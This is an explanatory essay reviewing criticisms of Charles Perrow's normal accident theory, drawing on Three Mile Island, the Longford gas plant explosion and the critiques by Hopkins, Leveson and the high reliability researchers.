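# Criticisms of Charles Perrow's Normal Accident Theory

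## What does normal accident theory claim?

Normal accident theory tries to explain why serious accidents happen in nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and other hazardous technologies. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999). He argued that in some of these systems, the parts can affect one another in so many hidden ways, and failures spread so fast, that an accident will eventually happen however hard people try to prevent it. Some critics think the theory explains too few accidents, and others think Perrow gave up on engineering solutions too early.

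Perrow studied organisations and had never thought about industrial accidents until a US government commission asked him to help investigate the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, according to IEEE Spectrum's profile *A Career That's No Accident*. He wrote a background paper for the commission, then an article in 1981, and then the book. His own most compact statement of the theory is a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal* (2001).

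Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run can be perfect. Failures can come from the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or surroundings. Builders know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms. But occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way that designers didn't foresee and training didn't cover. The combination bypasses the safeguards and confuses the operators, and if the system leaves them no time to recover, part or all of it fails.

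### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, heated water in a closed loop under high pressure. That loop passed its heat to a second loop, whose steam drove the turbine. Ohio University's *Book Review*, a set of course notes on Perrow's book, gives the order of events on 28 March 1979. Two pumps in the second loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but closed valves blocked their flow. Someone had shut the valves for maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown they were closed.

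Heat now had no way out. The reactor shut itself down, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so pressure in the first loop rose. A relief valve opened to relieve it, as it should have, and then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Nothing on the panel showed the valve's actual position.

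Perrow's four failures were the stopped pumps, the shut valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. All four came within thirteen seconds. Perrow notes that three had happened before and that the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them on its own.

Together they caused a serious accident. About a third of the coolant drained through the open valve over 140 minutes. Pumps came on to inject fresh water. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, but they could see that the pressurizer, a tank normally half full of steam that cushions the loop against shocks, was filling with water. They had been trained never to let it fill completely, because a full tank can't absorb shocks and pipes may break. So they cut back the pumps, even though the core was already short of water. More than half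 the core melted. Perrow thought the rest might have melted too without the insight of someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident.

Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, blamed the operators, and the President's Commission that investigated the accident mostly did too. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow replied that the operators' mistake was a mistake only in retrospect, because they had to decide about the injection pumps before they could know what kind of leak they had. After the accident, the industry told operators to keep the pumps running. Several months later that instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the industry returned to a rule closer to the old one.

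Perrow describes at length the warnings that preceded the accident. In September 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same cut. The plant was running at about nine percent of capacity, and they found the open valve before it did any damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then wrote a memo urging the company to alert every plant with this equipment. The memo passed between departments for months, and nobody had sent it out when Three Mile Island failed. The commission saw this as a breakdown in communication, but Perrow thought the memo stood out only because of the accident. Before then it had looked like any other warning, at a time when utilities were sending the nuclear regulator some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year.

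Perrow wrote in 2001 that people at all levels of the company that ran the plant "did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents". But his alarm came from the possibility that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had tried hard.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's 1981 article treated interactivity and tight coupling as the same idea, describing parts that are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'". The book separates them, and the theory depends on this distinction.

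Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden ways. Its opposite is linearity, where one step leads to the next in an expected order. Perrow lists several markers of complexity. One is indirect information, like the light at Three Mile Island. Another is the common-mode connection, in which several parts depend on a single component and fail along with it. A third is proximity, which can let parts affect each other even when nobody designed a connection between them. *Normal Accidents* illustrates this with the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then past a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

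Complexity in this sense has little to do with sophistication. Perrow counts building fighter aircraft as linear, though the work is far from simple. Complexity is also a matter of degree, and he cautions that even in the most complex system, most interactions are linear.

Tight coupling is the absence of slack, delay or alternatives, so trouble in one part of a system spreads before anyone can stop it. Operators cannot pause the process, there is only one way to reach the goal, and any backup has to be designed in from the start. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. The Babcock & Wilcox reactor was tightly coupled even by nuclear standards. Perrow wrote that its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 for other firms' designs.

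Since a system can have either property without the other, Perrow drew a chart with four quadrants and placed about two dozen kinds of system on it. One example from each quadrant gives the idea:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

A fault halfway down an assembly line will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end, and the work can usually wait while someone fixes it. When part of a dam gives way, the engineers understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it, because they cannot isolate the broken part from the rest. A university has many unexpected interactions, and even values them, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and can delay or retract a bad decision. Of these four examples, only the nuclear plant combines unexpected interactions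 with failures that spread quickly. Perrow put chemical plants, aircraft, space missions and nuclear weapons in the same quadrant as the nuclear plant, and critics have disputed some of his placements.

A system's position on the chart can also change. According to Perrow, air traffic control became less tightly coupled once technology allowed controllers to keep aircraft apart in narrow lanes. The jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. He thought most systems become less complex where possible, and those that stay complex do so because the process requires it or because complexity is beneficial.

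### What makes an accident "normal"

Perrow reserved the term system accident, or normal accident, for an accident in which several failures interact in ways nobody anticipated. In a component failure accident, one failure leads to others along an expected path, as when a dam breaks. He held that component failure accidents are far more common and are preventable. The size of a disaster does not determine which kind it is. *Normal Accidents* classes the oil spill at Santa Barbara and the release of dioxin over Seveso, in Italy, as component failures.

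A system accident also does not need a culprit. Perrow writes that in the purest case nobody was under pressure to produce and "no one did anything seriously wrong", whether designer, manager or operator. Pressure to produce still makes such accidents more likely, because it increases the number of small failures that might combine. Owners have reason to resist the label, since blaming one broken valve or one careless operator lets them fix the fault and keep the plant, while blaming the way the whole system fits together means admitting that another accident will happen.

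The most misunderstood word in the theory is "normal," which means that the accident is inherent in the system, not that it happens often. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," Perrow wrote in the book. He was less consistent about how often normal accidents occur. In 1981 he called them "infrequent, but far from rare" and expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. By 2001 he called system accidents rare, because everything has to come together in just the wrong way.

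An accident needs even more bad luck to become a catastrophe. The explosion that wrecked the Flixborough chemical plant in England in 1974 could have killed more people, but it happened on a Saturday, when few workers were in the plant and most of the townspeople were away shopping.

Perrow argues that adding safeguards is not a simple solution, because each one is another part that can fail in its own ways and affect neighbouring parts. He cites a Ranger probe that reached the moon with its power supplies drained because a testing circuit added for safety had short-circuited.

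There is a different problem with relying on better management. A tightly coupled system needs someone at the top, with a view of the whole, to give orders that others carry out at once. But if its interactions are also complex, only the people closest to the equipment can work out what is going wrong, and they need the freedom to act on it. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to provide central control and local discretion at the same time.

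### What Perrow wanted done

If neither safeguards nor management can remove the risk, Perrow asks whether the system should be run at all. His answer depends less on how often accidents happen than on how bad the worst one could be. He concluded that society should abandon, sharply scale back, or completely redesign systems that could kill hundreds of people in one accident or contaminate large areas of land. The redesign would have to make their interactions more linear and their coupling looser. In the book, he listed nuclear power and nuclear weapons among the systems to abandon.

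Perrow also considered who would be harmed. As the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*'s 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* explains, he distinguished a system's operators and its users, such as passengers, from bystanders and from future generations. He judged nuclear power so harshly partly because it could harm great numbers of people who had no part in running or using it, including people not yet born.

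Redesign has a drawback, usually lower efficiency. Perrow mentions Canada's nuclear reactors, reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. To get cheaper power, American utilities had enlarged a small naval design to a size he considered unsafe. Other changes would have smaller drawbacks. For example, he saw no engineering need to store spent fuel on top of a nuclear plant, where a power failure could set it off.

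### The first rival and the later critics

The earliest challenge came from high reliability researchers at Berkeley, who began in the mid-1980s to study organisations that ought to have had accidents but had not. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that she and her colleagues Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin started with three cases: the US Navy's large aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They found that people trained constantly and checked one another's work. They also found that decisions followed the hierarchy in routine operations but passed to whoever knew most in an emergency, regardless of rank, which bears directly on Perrow's dilemma about control.

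Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998), of the Berkeley group, granted in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that the idea of "normal" accidents seemed well grounded in both theory and experience. Perrow called the group's high reliability theory "a somewhat competing theory". He preferred the conclusion of the political scientist Scott Sagan, who had tested both views against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found high reliability theory inadequate.

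Two later critics, Andrew Hopkins and Nancy Leveson, criticized the theory itself. Hopkins is an emeritus professor of sociology at the Australian National University who has spent much of his career studying industrial disasters. He was an expert witness at the Royal Commission into the 1998 explosion at Exxon's gas plant near Melbourne, and he advised the US Chemical Safety Board on BP's accidents at Texas City and in the Gulf of Mexico. Leveson is a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the author of a rival accident model called STAMP.

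Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, and in a later article he questions whether even Three Mile Island belongs in it. He also objects that Perrow defined his concepts too loosely for anyone to tell which systems and accidents the theory covers. Leveson's main objection is to the word "inevitable". In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) credit Perrow with finding two properties that make systems dangerous, but argue that engineers can design systems with less of both.

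## How many accidents does the theory explain?

Hopkins thinks the theory explains very few accidents. In his 1999 paper, he also argues that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects, that recent attempts to expand it have replaced it with something else, and that it has very limited relevance to policy.

Perrow never claimed that his theory explained many accidents. Even in *Normal Accidents* he called system accidents "uncommon, even rare". Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, agrees that the theory applies to very few accidents and notes that Perrow himself was very restrictive about which ones it covered. So Perrow and Hopkins mostly disagree about how much this rarity matters. A theory that explains only a few accidents can still be correct. But it would be in doubt if it didn't fit its best-known example, and Hopkins went on to argue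 that it didn't fit Three Mile Island.

### The famous disasters

After *Normal Accidents* came out in early 1984, four disasters seemed to confirm its theory: the gas release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. When the second edition appeared, MIT Technology Review wrote that these disasters had borne out Perrow's warnings "perfectly".

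Perrow disagreed. "None of these were truly system accidents," he wrote in *Accidents, Normal*. He argued that designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in every case, and that all four accidents were "clearly avoidable".

This concession is a big one because it means Perrow's theory of system accidents doesn't explain the deaths at Bhopal, which he put at between 4,000 and 10,000. He used Bhopal to make a point about luck. Hundreds of chemical plants had been capable of a similar disaster for decades, and only one had produced it. The US government counted 17 US releases over 20 years that had Bhopal's potential but lacked the other conditions, such as wind in the wrong direction or a crowded neighbourhood with no warning.

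Perrow also had to explain why people fail to prevent preventable accidents. He blamed pressure to produce, investigations that protect the powerful by blaming operators, and owners who pass the cost of accidents to the public. For example, a large reinsurance company found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property carefully. It cut its inspectors and encouraged those who remained to sign up riskier properties, and the public bore the cost of the extra fires and explosions. None of these explanations requires complexity or tight coupling, and they are close to Hopkins's.

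Perrow still classed Three Mile Island, the accident he built the theory on, as a system accident. He also counted several close calls at other nuclear plants and a number of chemical, aircraft and marine accidents that killed people without becoming catastrophes.

### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

*Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (Hopkins, 2001) argues that it was not, and that management failures, particularly in communicating information, readily explain the accident, as they do a wide variety of other disasters. Hopkins also suggests that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and points out that explaining the accident by management failures does this equally well.

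Perrow's own 1981 article contains a lot of evidence for this view. The relief valve that stuck open had failed at least 11 times at other plants and once before in the same reactor. The misleading light was a cheap response to that earlier failure. Two weeks before the accident, staff had taken three auxiliary feedwater pumps out of service and left them out, in violation of federal regulations.

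Perrow's definition depends on how failures combine, so it makes no difference that three of the four failures he identified at Three Mile Island had happened before. It matters much more that Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had foreseen the most dangerous part of the combination. The authority was a utility considering a similar reactor. His report described how a leak could make pressure rise in the pressurizer while it fell in the core, and how operators worried about the pressurizer would then cut back the injection pumps. The nuclear regulator received the report in November 1977, and Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978. The company took nine months to reply that it had already considered these matters.

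Before the accident at Three Mile Island, operators at Davis-Besse had made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling water. Perrow wrote that Three Mile Island seemed "almost a simulation of two previous accidents at other plants". That is hard to reconcile with his claim, in the same article, that normal accidents are unanticipated.

Perrow answered that an organisation can't necessarily use a warning just because somebody has written it down. He called "failure in communication" the phlogiston of organisational problems, after the imaginary substance that chemists once used to explain burning. The Babcock & Wilcox manager who held up the warning memo insisted that he had given it low priority because new safety standards had created more urgent work. Perrow thought he was right, and that the priority looked wrong only in retrospect. Even if the memo had reached the control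 room, the operators would have had to remember it among their other instructions and recognise that this was the accident it described. Perrow also wasn't sure that connecting the industry more closely would help. If some seventy plants, the regulator, the builders and the laboratories all passed on every warning, they would receive more than they could handle.

This argument is partly convincing. Experts at Babcock & Wilcox delayed the memo partly because they feared that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer. They had a real technical disagreement, and better communication might not have resolved it in time.

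But the argument about hindsight also applies to accidents that Perrow considered avoidable, because almost any warning is easier to pick out afterwards. He mentions the cargo doors of the DC-10 airliner, which blew open twice before a third failure brought down a full aircraft. He suggests that there were economic reasons to keep running the risk, not that nobody could have understood the warnings. To treat Three Mile Island differently, he needs some way to tell a warning that people couldn't interpret from one that they neglected. This is difficult because engineers at two separate organisations had described the same danger well over a year before the accident.

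Three Mile Island is therefore a weak example of an accident that nobody foresaw, but a better example of one that control room staff couldn't understand while it was happening. Perrow treats these two features as parts of the same thing, but Hopkins's objection mainly affects the claim that nobody foresaw the accident.

### How Hopkins explains an accident

Hopkins's account of the Longford explosion shows what he would replace the theory with. Exxon's subsidiary Esso Australia ran the Longford gas processing site near Melbourne. On 25 September 1998, operators set a bypass valve incorrectly, and liquid spilled into other parts of the system. This eventually stopped the pumps that circulated warm oil. Without the oil, a heat exchanger became so cold that it turned brittle. When operators restarted the flow of warm oil, the exchanger cracked and the escaping gas ignited. The explosion killed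 two men and injured eight others, and the state of Victoria lost its gas supply for two weeks.

Esso blamed its operators for the explosion, but Hopkins traces their mistakes to other people's decisions in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*. An AcciMap is a diagram of causes, with the physical events at the bottom and the company, the government and society above them. An arrow from one box to another means that the second would not have happened without the first.

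Many of the causes trace back to cost-cutting. In 1992 Esso moved its engineers from Longford to Melbourne. Without them, operators got used to running the plant with alarms sounding, and on the day of the accident no one on site knew enough to warn them against putting warm oil into the frozen exchanger. Esso also indefinitely postponed a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) of the plant that later exploded, although the site's other two plants had each had one. In a HAZOP, a team systematically imagines everything that might go wrong in a plant and works out how to prevent it or respond. Hopkins thinks the postponed study would have identified the danger of losing the warm oil.

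Esso's way of measuring safety made things worse. The company counted injuries that kept people off work, and had cut them almost to zero. Maintenance staff therefore gave priority to faults that might cause slips and falls. They left a safety-critical valve unrepaired for two weeks, so operators were working the bypass by hand. A month before the explosion, the warm oil flow had failed and ice had formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch. Nobody entered this in the incident reporting system, because staff used it for injuries and events that might cause them.

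Exxon encouraged but didn't require its subsidiaries to carry out HAZOPs, and its auditors overlooked the missing study when they gave Esso a favorable report. The state government relied mostly on self-regulation at Longford. It had not followed a federal recommendation to make companies running such sites show a regulator how they would control each hazard. Hopkins puts market competition, which drove Esso to cut costs, at the top of the diagram.

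Hopkins then argues that the complexity of this causal chain counts against Perrow's theory. Breaking any one link would probably have prevented the explosion, so people in many positions had a chance to prevent it. He concludes that "this very complexity is what makes accidents so preventable".

This is true of Longford in hindsight, when investigators know which links mattered, but it is less clear that it helps beforehand. Perrow complained that investigators blame conditions A and B after an accident but never look at the plants that had A and B and no accident. Hopkins (2014) later made a related point himself in *Issues in safety science*, arguing that analysing the causes of one accident doesn't lead directly to recommendations for preventing others. Such recommendations need further argument or evidence.

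*Safety and accident analysis*, a review of his book on Longford, describes a better argument from the book. Engineers only need to identify the hazard that many possible chains of events would lead to, such as the loss of warm oil in a gas plant or of coolant in a reactor. They don't need to foresee every chain. A procedure for responding to the loss of warm oil could have saved the Longford plant, whatever had stopped the pumps. Exxon's experts already knew from earlier incidents that extreme cold could make equipment brittle.

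The argument works less well for Three Mile Island, because a plan for a hazard is much less useful when operators can't tell that it is happening. The reactor had injection pumps for a loss of coolant, but the operators cut them back without knowing that the core was short of water.

By Perrow's definitions, Longford was probably a component failure accident, since Exxon's experts already understood how one failure could lead to the next. The prolonged fire looks more like what his theory describes. Pipes connected the damaged plant to its two neighbours in ways that people on site understood poorly, so gas from the other plants kept feeding the fire and workers took a long time to isolate it. But these connections only prolonged the accident and didn't start it. Longford shows how much Perrow's theory leaves out, even in an industry with the kind of hazardous, tightly connected plants that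 worried him most, though it doesn't refute the theory.

### Did Sagan extend the theory or replace it?

Adding to the theory can make it cover more accidents. Perrow thought Scott Sagan had done this in his study of the American nuclear weapons system, by developing two ideas that deserved more emphasis.

The first was bounded rationality, the limits on how much information people can take in and process. Perrow connects it with the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems and solutions meet almost at random as people come and go. The other was group interests, which in the nuclear weapons system made training ineffective and often kept people from learning from accidents. Production pressures and "macho" values took priority over safety.

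Hopkins's 1999 paper objects to expansions of this type, arguing that theorists who bring in organisational sociology, interest groups and power replace Perrow's theory rather than expand it. Perrow himself saw Sagan's work as an expansion. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2010) lists a 1994 article on Sagan's book with the subtitle "the Enhancement of the Theory of Accidents", and in 2001 he wrote that Sagan had added another reason why accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems were inevitable.

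Sagan's factors, confusion and group interests, extend Perrow's theory only if complexity and coupling still help explain the accidents. Perrow says that risky systems magnify both factors. If he is right, confused or self-interested people will cause more serious accidents in a missile force than in a university, partly because of how the system is structured. But group interests can also cause accidents in simple systems, where one neglected repair is enough. If they explain an accident on their own, Perrow's original theory adds nothing to the explanation. His purest case was an accident in which nobody did anything seriously wrong, and it's hard to say that of people who put their group's interests ahead of safety.

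Perrow's praise for another study raises the same difficulty. Scott Snook examined how two American fighters shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, even though the helicopters were flying an announced route and the fighters had first flown past to inspect them. Perrow admired Snook for combining psychology and the garbage can model with normal accident theory, and for showing that all three were necessary. This is good evidence that the theory can contribute to an explanation, but it also means that complexity and coupling were not enough to explain even a case Perrow chose to highlight.

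Perrow's book may have contained more than one theory from the beginning. Le Coze (2015), in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, accepts that the book's technological determinism is too restricted to account for the social nature of accidents. But he finds a second message in it, which he considers arguably its most valuable. Le Coze (2020), in *Post Normal Accident*, titles a chapter "Hopkins, the Unofficial Theorist of NA" (normal accident).

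Hopkins and Perrow were often suspicious of the same people. *Storytelling or theory building?*, a study of Hopkins's career, traces his approach to earlier writing on white-collar crime and the crimes of the powerful. Perrow complained that elites were causing more and more risky systems to be built.

### Is a narrow theory still useful?

In 2009 Perrow defended the theory as an explanation of one small class of accidents. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia had tried in *Human Relations* to reconcile it with high reliability theory, partly by giving time a role, and Perrow rejected the attempt in a brief commentary. According to the three researchers' summary, he allowed that the misuse of bureaucratic power could explain some accidents. But he held that complexity and coupling don't depend on how long a system has been operating, and that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an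 organisation follows high reliability practices. He thought high reliability theory couldn't explain these accidents, so he wanted to keep his own theory alongside the others.

Hopkins had given the theory a similar scope ten years earlier. It is unclear whether Perrow ever answered him directly. Perrow's publication list, which runs to October 2010, includes no reply to Hopkins among its titles, but the list is incomplete, since it omits the *Human Relations* commentary.

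Hopkins thinks such a narrow theory has little to offer policy. He also thinks the dispute has "practical consequences for the way we go about accident prevention", a remark Bourrier quotes with approval. For example, a manager who believes an accident is inevitable has less reason to pay for a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) or keep engineers on site.

Perrow could reply that his advice to abandon certain systems depends on how bad the worst accident could be, not how often accidents happen. But his concession about the famous disasters weakens this reply. Bhopal showed that a chemical plant can kill thousands of people, and he called that accident avoidable. Someone could argue for closing such plants because their owners can't be trusted to run them carefully, without mentioning complexity. Several of Perrow's other proposals, such as moving plants away from cities and making owners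 pay for accidents, would help with both normal and avoidable accidents. His theory adds a reason to worry about plants that are run well.

That reason is persuasive only if well-run plants have system accidents, and Hopkins came to doubt that anyone had found such an accident. In 2014 he wrote that normal accident theory "fails to explain any real accident". He criticised high reliability theory almost as strongly, because he thought it impossible to identify real organisations that fit it.

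This goes further than his 1999 paper, which accepted that the theory explained a small category of accidents. Rejecting Three Mile Island as an example isn't enough to justify the claim, because Perrow had others, including the tanker that grazed a wreck and then exploded in its engine room. But each example can be disputed in the same way, because an investigator who looks for a management failure can nearly always find one. Perrow wrote in 1981 that investigators similarly dig through the wreckage until they find something that can pass for a warning. He, however, could dismiss almost any warning as visible only in hindsight. To settle such cases, the two sides would need to agree beforehand on what counts as an interaction that nobody could have foreseen.

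## Can complexity and coupling be identified, and do they predict accidents?

If researchers could measure complexity and coupling in advance, they could rate many plants, wait a few years and see which ones had accidents. Arguments about individual accidents would then matter less. Hopkins thinks Perrow's concepts are too ill-defined for anyone to tell what the theory covers, and Leveson's group agrees. The group's most detailed criticism is in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009).

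### What the terms mean

Perrow explains complexity largely through a list of features, such as shared components and indirect information. Leveson and colleagues call this an incomplete "laundry list". Engineers distinguish several types of complexity, including structural and dynamic, and several types of coupling, because parts can depend on each other for timing, control or data. The right protection depends on the type, but Perrow gives each system only one rating for complexity and one for coupling.

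The group also wrongly claims that Perrow does not define coupling. An online essay, *when accidents are normal*, quotes the definition from his book, where tight coupling means "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items".

Engineers use the word "coupling" differently from Perrow. For them, it usually means how much, and in what way, the behaviour of one part can affect another. Coupling in this sense creates complexity, so Leveson and colleagues object to Perrow treating the two as independent. Perrow's own definition has more to do with time and slack, so he can call a dam tightly coupled even though it has few interactions that could confuse anyone.

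Perrow defines an accident as a failure that damages more than one unit of a system and disrupts the system's output. Leveson and colleagues point out that this leaves out death and injury, so an event that killed hundreds of people but damaged no part of the system would not count as an accident. The omission probably affects few of Perrow's conclusions, since his advice on which systems to abandon depends on how many people they could kill. But the definition makes his theory hard to compare with safety records, which often count deaths.

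The computer scientist Peter Ladkin makes a logical objection in *Perrow's `System Accidents'*. Perrow described complexity and coupling as characteristics that "inevitably will produce an accident". Ladkin replies that they are states, while an accident is an event, and a state can't normally produce an event unless something else happens first.

Ladkin accepts that Perrow didn't quite mean this, and Perrow's full account does include the missing events, the small failures that combine. The correction still matters because accident rates can't be predicted from complexity and coupling alone. Two plants with identical designs can have very different records if one is badly maintained and has more small failures.

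### Rating industries instead of designs

Perrow's chart gives all nuclear plants one position and all aircraft another. Leveson and colleagues argue that designs within an industry vary too much to share a single position. Perrow rates space missions as complex and tightly coupled, but they say spacecraft designers use very conservative, loosely coupled designs. They suspect that he generalised from American nuclear power, which historically had to use one basic design for political reasons.

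Perrow knew that designs differed, and his own comparisons between reactors support the group's argument that the design is the right thing to rate.

Leveson and colleagues also object that the chart covers only the likelihood of an accident and ignores the hazard, meaning the event that people want to avoid. Perrow considered the transformation of materials a characteristic of high-risk systems. Bakeries transform materials too, and he attributed their safety to their linear interactions. Leveson and colleagues think this explanation is wrong. A bakery could have complex interactions and still be safe from a major explosion or toxic release because, unlike a refinery or chemical plant, it doesn't contain enough energy or poison.

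The objection is correct about bakeries, but it is a weaker criticism of the chart as a whole. Perrow wrote that complex systems don't necessarily have catastrophic potential, and gave universities as an example. He meant the chart to show where failures are likely to interact and spread, and he considered the potential harm separately.

### Air traffic control

Ratings of air traffic control vary widely. Perrow's chart puts "airways" among the linear, tightly coupled systems. *Accidents, Normal* opens by listing air transport, including its traffic control, among complex and tightly coupled systems. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow wrote that better organisation and technological fixes had reduced both the complexity and the coupling of air traffic control.

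High reliability researchers treated air traffic control as complex and tightly coupled, so its good safety record seemed to contradict Perrow. Leveson and colleagues reply that it is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors that don't interact, and they limited and controlled the points where one controller hands an aircraft to another. Different types of flight use different parts of the airspace. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous, and onboard warning devices help maintain this distance.

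Dulac and colleagues go further and argue that air traffic control is neither complex nor tightly coupled, even by Perrow's definitions. They note that the high reliability researchers themselves described organisations with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". People with that much knowledge should rarely encounter interactions they can't understand. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the safety of such simple, loosely coupled systems seems to support Perrow.

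This is a good reply to the high reliability researchers, but it doesn't settle how to rate air traffic control. Distance between aircraft is a form of slack, which suggests loose coupling. But an aircraft in flight can't wait for long, and Perrow's first sign of tight coupling is that a process can't wait.

The answer may also depend on where the aircraft are. Leveson and colleagues describe near misses at busy airports in which a pilot abandoned a landing and came too close to an aircraft taking off on a perpendicular runway. Neither the pilot nor an individual controller had enough information about the whole system to avoid this. Two aircraft in separate sectors high above the airport would have been much less likely to affect each other.

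Complexity and coupling can also change from one day to the next. *organisational accidents and resilience organisations six perspectives*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes the organisational theorist Karl Weick's analysis of the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife. The airport was extremely crowded that day, visibility was poor, and very large aircraft were using a narrow runway. For the controllers, the system must have been more complex and more tightly coupled than usual. Weick argued that communication errors between the tower and the two aircraft then increased both complexity and coupling further.

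SINTEF's example is a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of gas from a well, at the Snorre A oil platform. The people who planned the work on the well didn't consider it particularly complex or dangerous. After losing control of the well, the crew couldn't observe directly what was happening. They had only vague signs, such as the absence of an expected pressure increase, and learned little even from the first gas alarms. They understood the problem only when someone saw huge amounts of gas coming up through the sea.

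The recovery was no simpler. The crew needed more drilling mud to control the well, but a supply vessel bringing it might have ignited the gas. They needed the main power supply to pump the mud, but it was off because it might also have ignited the gas. SINTEF concludes that a system of apparently moderate complexity can become dramatically more complex during an accident.

Complexity is difficult to use for predicting accidents because a system's rating may change after an accident happens. Someone might have rated Snorre A as fairly linear on an ordinary day but would probably have rated it as complex after the blowout.

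### Perrow's footnote

In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admits that he may have inferred some of his ratings from a rough idea of how often each system had system accidents. For example, an analyst might reason that air traffic control has few accidents, so it "must" not be highly complex and tightly coupled, and then look for evidence of this. Perrow had developed the scheme by examining the same systems that he rated, so he saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity". He thought that a proper test would need new systems, more rigorous concepts and different placements of the systems he had already rated.

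Leveson and colleagues propose to solve the problem by rating actual designs. An engineer would carefully define the types of complexity and coupling, then look for them in each design. They expect the results to be very different from Perrow's.

This would be a clear improvement, but it wouldn't remove the circularity unless the engineers rated the designs without knowing which had failed. The group's own account of air traffic control has this weakness. They can point to specific features that loosen the coupling, but they already knew the system was safe when they looked for them.

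### The accident record

Leveson and colleagues also argue that if Perrow is right, complex and tightly coupled industries should have more accidents than others. But no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and commercial aircraft have a remarkably low accident rate. Perrow places most manufacturing among the linear, loosely coupled systems, yet many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Mining is also fairly low on his chart but has always been dangerous.

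The refineries and chemical plants are a poor counterexample. Perrow's chart places chemical plants among the complex and tightly coupled systems, separate from manufacturing. If they have many accidents, that fits his theory better than it fits the group's criticism.

Mining accidents don't contradict Perrow either, since he expected linear systems to have plenty of component failure accidents. Because "normal" is "not a statement of frequency", a low overall accident rate in aviation is also compatible with the theory.

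Perrow also did not expect his ratings to match the number of deaths. In *Normal Accidents*, written before the Bhopal disaster, he remarked that petrochemical plants had caused very little human suffering as disasters go, leaving aside pollution. The deadliest accident he cited was a 1921 explosion in Germany that killed 550 people.

The evidence on nuclear weapons is harder to interpret. A weapon can have an accident without a nuclear explosion, and Scott Sagan found many near misses. Leveson and colleagues themselves say his findings could show either how lucky people have been or how well protected the weapons are.

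The comparison also lacks a common measure. Dulac and colleagues write that safety should be compared by calculating accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation, which the 2009 paper doesn't do. Even published rates can be misleading. According to *Accidents, Normal*, petrochemical companies increasingly gave their riskiest maintenance work to poorly trained contractors, whose deaths didn't appear in the industry's safety statistics.

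A fair test would count only system accidents and compare their frequency in different kinds of system. But this would require deciding which accidents were system accidents, and Perrow and Hopkins disagreed even about Three Mile Island.

### What could count against the theory?

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the theory doesn't appear to be falsifiable, for two reasons. However long a system has run without a normal accident, it could still have one. And whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system.

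Whether anyone had foreseen how the failures at Three Mile Island would interact depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Nobody at the plant had, but elsewhere in the nuclear industry Carlyle Michelson had described the most dangerous part of the interaction more than a year earlier. Silvast and Kelman still want people to learn the theory and use it when they design and run technology. They argue that even if it is a truism, society doesn't behave as though it were true.

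Perrow's later writing makes the theory even harder to test. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, he recalled in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies* that in 1984 he had expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Two happened in the next three decades, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but he said neither was a normal accident, because in a normal accident "everyone tries very hard to play safe". The two disasters therefore support his warning about nuclear power but not his explanation of why such accidents happen.

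That definition may also exclude Perrow's main example, Three Mile Island, because he doubted that the company there had tried very hard. Earlier he had expected blameless conduct only in the purest cases, but the definition seems to require it in every normal accident. Hopkins complained about this kind of ambiguity.

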